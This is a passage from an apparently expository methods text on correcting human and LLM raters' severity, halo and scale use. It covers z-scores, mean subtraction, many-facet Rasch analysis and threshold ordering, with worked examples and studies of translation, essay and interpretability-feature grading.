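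Subtracting each rater's mean removes the difference between methods when each rater grades a different one. Suppose Ana gives three explanations from method A scores of 9, 8 and 7, and Chloe gives three from method B scores of 5, 4 and 3. Suppose too that they are equally strict this time, and A really is four points better. After subtraction, both sets of scores become +1, 0 and −1, and A's lead falls to zero, as it would whatever the true difference was.

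With a less extreme split, subtracting each rater's mean erases only part of the lead. If three quarters of Ana's explanations come from A and three quarters of Chloe's from B, subtraction keeps 75 percent of the true difference. If both shares are nine tenths, it keeps only 36 percent. A regression or many-facet Rasch analysis that estimates rater and method effects together avoids this loss if each rater grades some explanations from both methods.

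Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found that converting grades to z-scores in an annual translation competition could help systems that shared batches with bad ones. Annotators graded sentences in batches, many of which contained translations from only some of the competing systems. When Knowles removed the lowest-ranked system and recalculated the z-scores, the order of the remaining systems changed in 18 of 25 rankings. It changed in only 4 of another 21 rankings, where almost every batch had included every system. Many of the changes were small, but removing a system would not have changed the others' raw averages at all.

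In the fourth panel, Ana grades three explanations 9, 6 and 3, while Ben grades the same three 7, 6 and 5. They agree on the ranking, and both have a mean of 6. Subtracting that mean leaves +3, 0 and −3 for Ana but +1, 0 and −1 for Ben, so they still disagree about how far apart the explanations are. Their z-scores are the same: +1, 0 and −1.

Z-scores work here because Ben has a consistent view that he expresses in a narrow range. But a narrow range can also mean that a rater hardly distinguishes between the items. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, describe an annotator who scored 100 translations on a slider from 0 to 100 and only gave scores from 83 to 87. The standard deviation was about 0.8, so a one-point difference becomes about 1.3 standard deviations after z-scoring. An annotator whose scores had a standard deviation of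 20 would need a 26-point difference for the same effect. In an earlier version of this kind of slider, one point was about six pixels wide.

Z-scores also preserve the shape of a rater's distribution. Some of the annotators mostly used the ends of the scale, and others kept close to the tick marks. For grades from 1 to 5, *ReasonEdit* (2026) instead converts each grade to its percentile among that rater's own grades. Percentiles reduce differences in shape, but they are just as misleading as z-scores when raters grade items of different quality.

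### Errors that survive subtraction

Subtracting a rater's mean takes the same number from all of their grades, so it can't remove an error that varies between grades, such as halo, which differs from one explanation to the next. In the earlier halo example, the correlation between two raters would still be only 0.44 after this subtraction.

Subtracting each rater's mean also doesn't remove a rater's preference for particular methods or features. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models grade their own and one another's answers on MT-Bench from 1 to 10. Qwen and Claude were almost equally strict, with average grades of 7.96 and 7.79. But Qwen gave its own answers an average of 8.02, while Claude gave them 5.99. After each judge's mean is subtracted, the two still differ by 1.9 points on Qwen's answers.

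Subtracting each rater's mean also doesn't correct drift. If Ben grades one point more leniently in the second half of a session, his early scores are half a point too low after subtraction and his late scores half a point too high. Subtracting a separate mean for each half would remove the drift, but also any real difference in quality between the halves.

Subtracting each rater's mean also fails to remove an error that all raters share, such as accepting the "-s" explanation of the "Hates" feature, because that error becomes part of the feature effect.

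Raters may choose the same label for different reasons. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked raters to explain how complete an answer was, then had GPT-4 use a rubric to turn each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100. This brought the scores closer to those that experts gave with the same rubric, but it did not affect agreement between the raters. When raters grade explanations of features, their written reasons could show whether they took off points because an explanation left out Subaru or because it was too vague.

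### Lost levels and noisy means

After subtraction, every rater's mean is zero, whether the explanations were excellent or useless, so the corrected grades can't show what share of features is interpretable. *ELQA* (Behzad, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports both raw averages and z-scores for answers to questions about English. A version of GPT-3 averaged 4.47 on one criterion, a z-score of −0.07, while the top-rated human answers averaged 4.49 on another, a z-score of 0.64. The z-scores differ because the other answers were much better on the first criterion than on the second.

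Adding the panel's overall mean back to the grades puts them at a level that depends on this panel's average severity. In the original table for Ana, Ben and Chloe, the overall mean was 6 and Chloe's was 4. If Chloe was the only one applying the rubric correctly, the corrected grades are two points too high. Correlations don't measure severity either. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLM essay judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human grades were similar.

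A rater's mean is also only an estimate. If raters grade different, randomly chosen features, the estimate of each rater's severity has an error variance of about

[V(feature) + V(leftover)] / n,

where n is the number of features per rater. Subtraction is roughly worthwhile when this is smaller than V(rater), the variance it is meant to remove. In the Ana, Ben and Chloe example, the variances were 3.5 for features, 1.5 for the leftover and 2.5 for raters, so subtraction would pay off with more than two features per rater. If the raters had been more alike, with a variance of 0.25, it would take more than 20.

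Having every rater grade a shared set of items removes V(feature) from the formula. Knowles and Lo studied a translation competition in which 8 to 17 annotators per language pair graded the same set of up to 100 passages before or alongside their other work. They recommend estimating each annotator's mean and standard deviation from such a calibration set. The competition sometimes normalized each batch separately, so two translations with the same grade from the same annotator could receive different z-scores. In the worst case, the rank correlation between an annotator's raw grades and z-scores fell to 0.76.

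How much work a calibration set adds depends on how much each rater grades. The set added about 3 percent to the median annotator's work for English–Chinese but more than 12 percent for English–Japanese. Most raters in DeepMind's Gated study graded 30 features or fewer, so ten shared features would have added at least a third to their work. Those features would have helped to show how much the proportion of interpretable features depended on the rater, but they would not have changed the comparison between SAEs.

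### How often a repeated study gives the same ranking

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested multiplication and z-scores on nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. Seven raters graded 15 English–German systems and six graded 13 English–Chinese systems, on the same 181 source documents. Three raters graded every system's translation of each document. The raters marked errors, which a formula converted into scores.

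There was no answer key, so the researchers asked how often a repeated study would give the same ranking. They simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, then compared studies with the same design in pairs. A pair is stable if every statistically significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. For example, if A significantly beats B and C significantly beats D in the first study, A must rank ahead of B and C ahead of D in the second. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs that are stable.

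A study can score well on this measure because it is too small. If the first study finds no significant differences, no result from the second can contradict it, so the pair counts as stable. This was probably not a serious problem with 13 or 15 systems, some of them far apart in quality. But a panel comparing two similar SAEs could get a probability near 1 because it rarely finds a difference.

| Design or correction | Effect on stability |
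|---|---|
| One rater grades all systems' translations of a document | About twice as stable as unrestricted assignment for English–German |
| Raters grade all systems equally often, but on different documents | Large gain over unrestricted assignment, though usually smaller than with the same document |
| Z-scores when one rater grades all translations of a document | Small to modest gain |
| Z-scores with unrestricted assignment | Clear gain, enough for English–Chinese to match the same-document design |
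| Multiplication with unrestricted assignment | Slightly smaller gain than z-scores |
| Z-scores when a few raters do most of the work | Clear gain |

Riley and colleagues also tried giving more weight to raters who found more errors, on the theory that experts miss errors more often than they invent them. The weighting helped little when assignment was unrestricted.

The researchers recommend z-scores only weakly, because the largest gains came in designs they advise against. They did not test subtraction alone, but it could not have changed the ranking when one rater graded all translations of a document. It would have lowered every system's score by the same amount, as it did for methods A and B in Ana and Chloe's balanced panel. The gain from z-scores in the one-rater design must therefore come from dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps raters with widely spread scores from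 dominating the average.

A panel comparing two explainers can follow the same-document design by having one rater grade both explanations of a feature. Two SAEs have different features, so a panel comparing them has to settle for the balanced design DeepMind used.

With a fixed number of ratings, grading each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than grading half as many documents twice. This is consistent with Anand's finding that more judges help, because the documents graded once were still divided among several raters. The study concerns only the stability of rankings, and a correction could make a ranking more stable but less accurate.

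### Later translation panels and rotating judges

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, used z-scores and gave all translations of a document to the same three raters. They still excluded one Chinese–English rater who had marked far more errors than the others, which removed 157 of 377 passages. Krippendorff's alpha for the remaining raters was only 0.22 to 0.36. It measured whether raters preferred the same translation in a pair, which doesn't depend on how harshly they score or how widely their scores spread. The low alpha therefore reflects disagreement about which translation was better.

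Having raters review earlier work can reduce such disagreement. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) had translators review errors that they or someone else had marked. Even when reviewing their own work, they found additional errors equal to 30 to 41 percent of the number they had originally marked. Agreement about which of two English–German translations was better, or whether they were equal, rose from 0.57 to about 0.65 when both sets of ratings had been reviewed. Rescaling could not have achieved this, because it can't recover errors that a rater never marked.

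Another option is to balance the raters from the start. Zhu and colleagues rotated five judges so that each graded the same number of every model's answers, and used the grades uncorrected. With five judgments per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 20 percent of simulated studies, compared with 33 percent when they drew judges at random and 51 percent when one judge graded everything. Unlike subtraction, rotation also balances preferences such as Qwen's for its own answers, because every model gets the same mix of judges. A bias that all five judges share would remain. Human panels can rotate too, if the organizers shuffle each method's explanations and assign them to the raters in turn.

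## Many-facet Rasch analysis and the number of rubric levels

Subtracting a rater's mean takes the same number of points off every grade, which can't be right near the ends of a scale. For example, a strict rater can't take two points off an explanation that already deserves the lowest grade. Many-facet Rasch analysis avoids this by modeling the probability of each grade instead of the grade itself. It can also show whether raters use all the levels of a rubric.

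### The probability of each grade

The model compares every grade k with the grade just below it:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = item quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold(k).

The left side is a log-odds, measured in logits. At 0 logits the two grades are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of the higher grade by about 2.7. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to get high grades on one part of the rubric, and the threshold is how hard it is to move up from one grade to the next.

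Suppose Ana and Chloe judge whether the tornado explanation is right by answering "No" (0), "Maybe" (1) or "Yes" (2). The explanation has a quality of 1 logit, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the two thresholds are −1 and 1. Ana is lenient (severity −1) and Chloe is severe (severity 1).

For Ana, the log-odds of "Maybe" over "No" are 1 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 3, and those of "Yes" over "Maybe" are 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. If "No" has a weight of 1, "Maybe" has e³ = 20.1 and "Yes" has e⁴ = 54.6. Each answer's probability is its weight divided by the total, 75.7. Chloe's log-odds are 1 and −1, so her weights are 1, 2.7 and 1.

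| Rater | "No" | "Maybe" | "Yes" | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (severity −1) | 1% | 27% | 72% | 1.71 |
| Average rater (severity 0) | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.40 |
| Chloe (severity 1) | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |

Ana's expected grade is 0.71 points higher than Chloe's. For an excellent explanation, with a quality of 4 logits, the difference would be only 0.11 points, because both would nearly always answer "Yes".

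Nobody knows these values in advance, so a program searches for the qualities, severities, difficulties and thresholds that make the observed grades most probable. Since only the differences between these values affect the grades, the program usually fixes the average severity at zero.

### Raters have to share items

Many-facet Rasch analysis can separate a rater's strictness from an explanation's quality only if the raters' work overlaps. A question published by JALT, an association of language teachers in Japan, describes a speech contest without this overlap. Nine teachers judged 51 students in three rooms, with three judges in each room, and the three highest scorers won prizes. Facets, a widely used program for this analysis, warned the organizer that there might be "3 disjoint subsets". The scores can't show whether a room with higher scores had better speakers or more lenient judges.

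DeepMind's panels have the same gap because only one rater graded each feature, on a single question. An analysis that estimated the quality of every feature would therefore have no data linking any two raters. Comparing the raters would require assuming that their random samples of features were equally good on average, as mean subtraction does.

The simplest remedy is a set of items that everyone grades. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (2000) evaluated this for a test of spoken English, where every rater scored the same six benchmark tapes as well as their own examinees.

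The people or explanations being graded can also link the raters. Linacre's *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* describes a plan in which each examinee writes several essays and a different judge grades each one. The judges are linked because they grade work by the same examinees. The plan needs 96 ratings, 8 percent of the number in the full design, but its estimates are imprecise. A panel grading explanations could similarly assign each criterion to a different rater. This would also prevent one rater's overall impression of an explanation from influencing its grades on all the criteria, but it requires the criteria to reflect the same underlying quality.

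Indirect links are noisier than direct ones. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the leftover variance was 1.5. If Ana and Ben share ten explanations, the standard error of the difference in their severity is √(2 × 1.5/10) = 0.55 points. If Chloe shares ten other explanations with Ben but none with Ana, the standard error of the difference between Ana and Chloe is 0.77 points, because it includes the noise from both links. Linacre, in *Missing and sparse data considerations*, cites a 2018 simulation by Wind and Jones in which small linking sets affected the estimates for raters more than those for examinees or tasks.

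For data already collected without links between subsets, the Winsteps Facets manual page *Subset connectedness* suggests adding plausible made-up grades with a very small weight. This lets Facets produce estimates, but any comparison between the subsets depends on the made-up grades.

### Fit, separation and fair averages

Fit statistics measure how far a rater's grades are from what the model predicts. Chloe's expected grade for the tornado explanation is 1, with a variance of 0.424. If she answers "Yes", the squared error divided by the variance is 1²/0.424 = 2.4. A "No" from Ana would be much more surprising, because her expected grade is 1.708 with a variance of 0.233, which gives 1.708²/0.233 = 12.5.

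A rater's outfit is the average of these numbers over all their grades. Infit is a similar average that gives less weight to grades the model can predict with high confidence. Both should be near 1. A much higher value means the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, and a much lower one means the rater is too predictable, perhaps because they give nearly every explanation the same grade. Outfit is unstable when a rater has given few grades. If Ana graded 20 explanations, her one surprising "No" would add about 0.6 to her outfit.

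Poor fit is a reason to review a rater's grades but not to discard them, since the surprising grades may be the correct ones.

Separation reliability shows how well the analysis tells the graded items apart:

(variance of quality estimates − average error variance) / variance of quality estimates.

The Rasch separation reliability for items resembles the generalizability coefficient and doesn't count rater severity as error. For raters, the same statistic means nearly the opposite, since a high value shows that they differ in severity by more than chance would explain. Halo can make the reliability for items look too high, as it does with Cronbach's alpha, because the model treats a rater's grades on different criteria as separate evidence.

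The fair average converts an estimate in logits back into the grade that an average rater would be expected to give. The tornado explanation has a fair average of 1.40. Winsteps' *Fair average* gives the example of two people who each receive a 3, one from a lenient rater and one from a severe rater. Their fair averages are 2.5 and 3.5, respectively.

A fair average corrects for differences in severity between graders, but not for the severity of the panel as a whole, because Facets normally fixes the average severity at zero. A researcher with outside evidence that the panel is too lenient can enter a correction, but it can't be estimated from the grades alone.

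### What the model assumes

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) points out that the standard model assumes all raters are equally consistent. Ana and Ben broke this assumption in the earlier example, since they had the same mean but Ana spread her grades three times as widely. The standard model has no parameter for that difference, so it would appear only in the fit statistics.

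The standard model also assumes that every criterion separates good explanations from bad ones equally well, and that each rater is equally severe on every item from start to finish. A rater who is harsh only on features for code violates the severity assumption, as does one who becomes more lenient when tired. Raters may also compare each item with the one before it, so an average explanation might get a lower grade after an excellent one.

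Mignemi and colleagues present a model that allows for most of these effects. It lets raters become better or worse at telling items apart as they work, but it doesn't include a gradual drift in severity. Small panels provide little information for estimating such effects. Mignemi and colleagues use five raters as an example of a panel too small for reliable conclusions about raters in general. If severity is normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for its standard deviation, estimated from five raters, runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even when each rater's severity is known exactly. For such panels, they recommend modeling each rater separately instead of trying to describe the population the raters came from.

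### A correction that changed the ranking

The clearest case of an adjustment that changed a result comes from *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026), which reanalyzed OpenAI's data on summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had graded the summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of AI models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

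Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale. The model had separate thresholds for each rater, so it could represent this habit as well as severity.

In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the AI models, and the best model trained with human feedback ranked third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresent the models, partly because severe raters such as rater 10 had graded the model that moved into first place.

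This explanation is less convincing because most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A severe rater would have lowered the scores of all 19 sources, so severity alone should not have changed the ranking much.

The new ranking may partly come from how the researchers fitted the model. They analyzed each source separately because they could not estimate a joint model with source as a facet. Each analysis has its own zero point, and the paper doesn't describe a step that puts the 19 analyses on a common scale. If most of the raters who graded one source were severe, an analysis that set their average severity to zero would treat them as average raters, and the source would still look worse than it was.

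Each rater also gave few grades. The data contain 6,312 ratings, or about 22 for each combination of rater and source. Many raters rarely used the lower levels, which left little information for estimating their thresholds at those levels. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that some estimates may be noisy and call the work a proof of concept.

Averaging in logits can change a ranking even without any differences between raters, because logits stretch the ends of the scale. Suppose method A writes one explanation with a quality of 0 logits and one with a quality of 4, while both of method B's explanations have a quality of 1.5. On the "No", "Maybe", "Yes" scale above, an average rater would be expected to give these grades:

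| Method | Average quality in logits | Expected grades | Average expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.00 and 1.95 | 1.48 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.57 and 1.57 | 1.57 |

Method A is ahead of method B in logits but behind it in grades. Researchers who use the model to compare methods should therefore also report fair averages, so that readers can see whether a new ranking comes from the raters or from the change of scale.

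### Humans and LLMs rating hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a much larger set of ratings. In an existing project, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten items, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate up to 5,990 of the comments on the same items.

Here a higher grade means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, but their severity varied. GPT-5.4 was at −0.18 logits and GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76, so GPT-OSS had about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers.

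These differences had little effect on the order of the comments. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated how hateful each comment was, once from the human ratings and once from the models' ratings, and the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.916. The difference in severity would have much more effect on the share of comments above a fixed cut-off. They compared two groups of raters, though, and didn't test whether adjusted scores rank the comments differently from raw ones.

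A single severity value also did not capture some of the disagreement. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected but were generally less ready to call a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65 percent of people called it dehumanizing, compared with 22 percent of the models. Interaction terms for each model-item pair captured such differences, and 30 of the 90 were statistically significant.

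The four least capable models graded significantly more severely when the researchers put the question about genocide first and the one about sentiment last. For GPT-OSS, the odds of choosing the less hateful of two neighboring answers rose by a factor of 1.84. A rubric for explanations could have a similar problem if an LLM judge grades confidence before evidence.

### When every rater grades every item

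*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) analyzed grades for 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) and 17 small open-weight language models graded coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5.

Separation reliability was 0.859 for the people and 0.948 for the models. Much of this gap comes from the difference in the number of raters. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability per rater of about 0.43 for people and 0.52 for models, and about 0.90 for a panel of eight models.

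The models were reliable as a group but did not agree closely with people. The correlation between the two groups' quality estimates was only 0.37. It rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues compared the three experts with the seven largest models, which had at least 7 billion parameters but were still small by current standards.

Cong and colleagues also measured how far the grades for each summary and criterion were from the Rasch model's predictions. People and language models mostly had trouble with different cases, with a rank correlation of 0.09 between their errors. Consistency, which requires checking a summary against the article, was relatively hard for the language models, while coherence was relatively hard for people. Excluding raters with an infit or outfit outside 0.5 to 1.5 did not change the main results.

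The paper doesn't compare raw and adjusted rankings of the summaries, but in a complete design like this one they have to be the same. With shared thresholds, the model gives a grade x a weight of e^(x × quality) multiplied by terms that don't depend on quality. Multiplying the weights for all of a summary's grades gives

e^(quality × total grade),

again multiplied by terms that don't depend on quality. The total grade is therefore all that the model needs to know about a summary. If the same raters grade every summary on every criterion, a higher total always leads to a higher estimate. For a crossed panel like Ana, Ben and Chloe's, the analysis can reveal severity and erratic grades, but it can't change the order of the explanations.

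Adjusting for rater severity can change the ranking of items when different raters grade different items, provided the design links the raters. It can also change how items compare with a fixed standard. It seems less useful for choosing an LLM judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, correcting for severity moved several judges by one place in the ranking, but random corrections produced changes at least as large.

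### How thresholds reveal too many levels

A threshold is the point where two neighboring grades are equally likely. In the example with three answers, the thresholds were −1 and 1. An average rater would give an explanation with a quality of 0 a "Maybe" 58 percent of the time and each of the other answers 21 percent of the time.

If the thresholds were 1 and −1 instead, the same explanation would get "Maybe" only 16 percent of the time and "No" and "Yes" each 42 percent of the time. "Maybe" would not be the most likely answer at any level of quality. Thresholds in the wrong order are called disordered, and they suggest that raters don't need the level in between or don't agree on when to use it.

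In a small study of creativity from the 1950s, three senior scientists rated seven junior scientists on five traits, using a scale from 1 to 9, according to Winsteps' *3 facet rating scale*. The counts come from Linacre (1997), in *Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds*.

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times used | 4 | 4 | 25 | 8 | 31 | 6 | 21 | 3 | 3 |

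The raters chose odd numbers for 84 of the 105 grades, so they effectively used closer to five levels than the nine available. The thresholds go up and down instead of rising steadily. Grade 6 was especially unreliable. The model estimated that scientists who received a 6 were less creative on average than those who received a 5, and the grade's outfit was 4.1, while Linacre's guidelines recommend values below 2.

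Merging grades 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 would leave three levels with 33, 45 and 27 grades. Linacre warns against merging automatically, because it discards information and because disordered thresholds don't prove that raters have the levels in the wrong order. A narrowly defined level can also produce disordered thresholds. Before merging, a researcher should check whether the average quality of the items rises from each level to the next, and whether the merged levels would still be meaningful.

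Raters may also use a level for more than one purpose. *Category Ordering and their Utility* mentions this as an alternative to the scale having more levels than people can distinguish. On a five-point rubric, for example, one rater might give a 3 to a vague explanation, and another might give a 3 to a specific one that is right about the inputs but wrong about the outputs. Splitting the criterion in two might fix that, but merging levels would not.

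The hate speech ratings show that even a very large group of raters may not be able to use five levels. Five of the original scale's ten items, including those on violence and genocide, had to be reduced to two levels. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the language models had disordered thresholds on the full versions of many of the same items. For dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds generally had no consistent order.

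Agreement statistics did not reveal this problem. Krippendorff's alpha among the models was fairly high for violence, at 0.76, but raters can agree well about which comments are violent without usefully distinguishing "agree" from "strongly agree". Cong and colleagues could not have found such a problem in their data because their method forced the thresholds to be in order.

Thresholds can also be too far apart. Linacre suggests a minimum gap of 1.4 logits for a three-level scale, a smaller minimum for scales with more levels, and always a gap of less than 5 logits. If the gap is wider than 5 logits, one level covers so much of the scale that it hides real differences, so adding a level there may help.

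### How many grades each level needs

Linacre recommends at least ten grades per level for conclusions about a wider population, but considers any number acceptable for giving feedback to the raters in one study. Small counts are a problem because a threshold depends roughly on the logarithm of the ratio between the counts of two neighboring levels, so when a level has only three or four grades, one more or one fewer can move the threshold a lot.

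A scale from 1 to 10 therefore needs at least 100 grades, and usually many more because raters don't use all the levels equally. If raters choose the lowest level 3 percent of the time, a study needs about 330 grades to expect ten at that level. A model with separate thresholds for each rater needs that many grades from every rater. Anthropic's 14-point total was the sum of five shorter scales with two to six levels each, so the guideline applies to those scales and not to the total.

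Too few levels also have a cost. Suppose two raters' underlying opinions have a correlation of 0.60 and follow a bell curve. If both raters can answer only "Yes" or "No" and split the explanations in half, the correlation between their answers falls to

(2/π) × arcsin(0.60) = 0.41.

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would then take six raters instead of three.

The benefit of extra levels shrinks quickly. In Chouman and colleagues' study, grades of the same conversation on a five-point scale had a variance of about 0.66. Rounding to whole points contributes roughly 0.083 (1/12) of that, so even an infinitely fine scale would remove only about 13 percent of the noise. Adding a tenth rater to the nine-person panel would remove slightly less.

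Preston and Colman (2000) cite a simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer with a similar result. Agreement between raters improved as the number of levels rose from two to seven, but hardly improved after that, even with 100 levels. Real raters may need fewer than seven. In a 2003 study summarized on Linacre's page, 330 schoolchildren rated their confidence in their writing on a ten-point scale. Four levels described their answers better than ten, and the four-level version worked as expected with another 668 children.

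### Three numerical ranges on six benchmarks

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models graded 150 items on all three scales. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, included judgments of toxicity, moral choices, summaries and chatbot answers.

The researchers averaged the grades within each group and measured agreement between the two averages with an intraclass correlation that counts differences in severity as error.

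| Scale | Human panel's reliability | LLM panel's reliability | Agreement between the panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but this doesn't show that six levels are best. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 37 out of 50. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the scale's endpoints rather than the number of levels.

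The lead over the 0–100 scale is also small, at 0.013. With 150 items, the 95 percent interval for an agreement of 0.853 would be about 0.80 to 0.89. The same raters graded the same items on all three scales, so the comparison is probably more precise than this interval suggests, but a gap this small is still weak evidence.

The scale with the highest agreement varied between benchmarks. It was 0–5 on four of the six, 0–100 on a test of sentence similarity, and 0–10 on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench result fits Anand's finding that judges did better with that test's own 1-to-10 instructions than with a 0-to-5 rubric. But each benchmark had only 25 items, so any of these differences could easily be due to chance.

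Agreement between people and models depended much more on the type of task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.91 for sentence similarity but only 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for MT-Bench. Grading an explanation of a feature is probably closer to grading a summary than to judging sentence similarity, since the rater has to decide whether a short text fits a larger body of evidence. A researcher who relied on the overall figure of 0.853 would therefore probably expect too much agreement.

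Individual models were also less consistent on the open-ended tasks. Li and colleagues converted each model's grades to a common range and compared them across the three scales. A model's average agreement with itself was 0.96 for moral choices but 0.74 for MT-Bench. Some of this inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs, since the models used a setting that lets their answers vary. Either way, comparing average grades from two studies that used different scales is risky.

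### Ratings from 0 to 100 in 2024

Interpretability researchers have used very fine scales too. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked machine learning researchers from an online community interested in AI safety to rate the interpretability of features and neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model, from 0 to 100. The raters saw activating passages and the tokens whose probability changed most when the feature was switched off, and they wrote a description before giving a rating.

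| What the raters graded | Random sample | Chosen for a grammar task | Chosen for a task on professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

The grammar task was to match a verb to its subject, and the professions task was to identify people's jobs from short biographies. For each task, Marks and colleagues selected the 30 features and 30 neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's answers.

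Random features scored 20 points higher than random neurons, which agrees with Anthropic's result from the year before. The appendix on the ratings doesn't give the number of raters or any measure of their agreement, so it's hard to say how precise the 20-point difference is. It also doesn't show how often raters used each number. If they mostly chose multiples of ten, the scale effectively had 11 levels rather than 101. Linacre's guideline would require at least 1,010 ratings to cover all 101 levels.

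The averages may also reflect a bias that changing the scale would not fix. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described features by topic, such as text about politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. This may partly explain why features for the grammar task scored 19 points lower than those for the task on professions.

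## Severity and halo in twelve LLM judges

The best measurements of severity and halo in LLM judges come from student essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 language models from four providers grade 2,377 essays, three times each. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the main analyses before collecting the grades.

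The sample included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Each of these essays gets 0 to 200 points on each of five competencies, in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. The other 1,400 essays, in English, come from four sets in ASAP, a public collection where two trained raters graded every essay. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, graded only the Portuguese essays because its provider withdrew access partway through the study.

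### Essays as a stand-in for explanations

Whether grading an essay or an explanation, the judge reads a text, compares it with a written rubric, and gives several grades on short scales. But an essay contains most of the evidence the judge needs, while an explanation of a feature has to be checked against passages outside it.

This difference could matter a lot for severity. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), language models graded answers to 24 exam questions, 16 of which had a published official answer. Differences between judges accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variance in scores, compared with 16.7 percent for the ENEM essays. Lin's six judges were two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, so the panel was less varied than Sunkavalli's. However, six judges from more expensive models gave nearly the same scores.

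Lin then changed the rubrics for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered the reliability of a single judge from 0.89 to 0.63 and raised scores by about 7 percent of full marks. A judge of explanations has passages to check against but no official explanation, which is somewhere between having an official answer and having none. The essay results may therefore overstate how much judges of explanations differ in severity.

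### Similar correlations, very different grades

On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
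| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

A correlation can't show severity because its formula subtracts each grader's own mean before comparing the grades. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a worker who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, while a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but if a summary needs a 7 to be acceptable, the worker accepts three of the five and the judge accepts none.

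The same thing happened in their data on AI responses to workplace tasks. Workers rated 61 percent of the responses acceptable. Across 33 combinations of model, prompt and settings, the judges accepted between 3 and 98 percent, and most were harsher than the workers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that three newer models gave lower average grades than people on six of seven datasets, which included essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. Severity in LLM judges is therefore not limited to ENEM or to the models in the audit.

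Interpretability papers can also hide judges' severity by reporting only the correlation between their grades. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, the two LLM judges' coherence grades had a rank correlation of 0.74. It would still be 0.74 if one judge had graded every feature a full point lower. The comparison between SAEs would still hold, but the best version of the new SAE would average less than its reported 3.72 out of 5.

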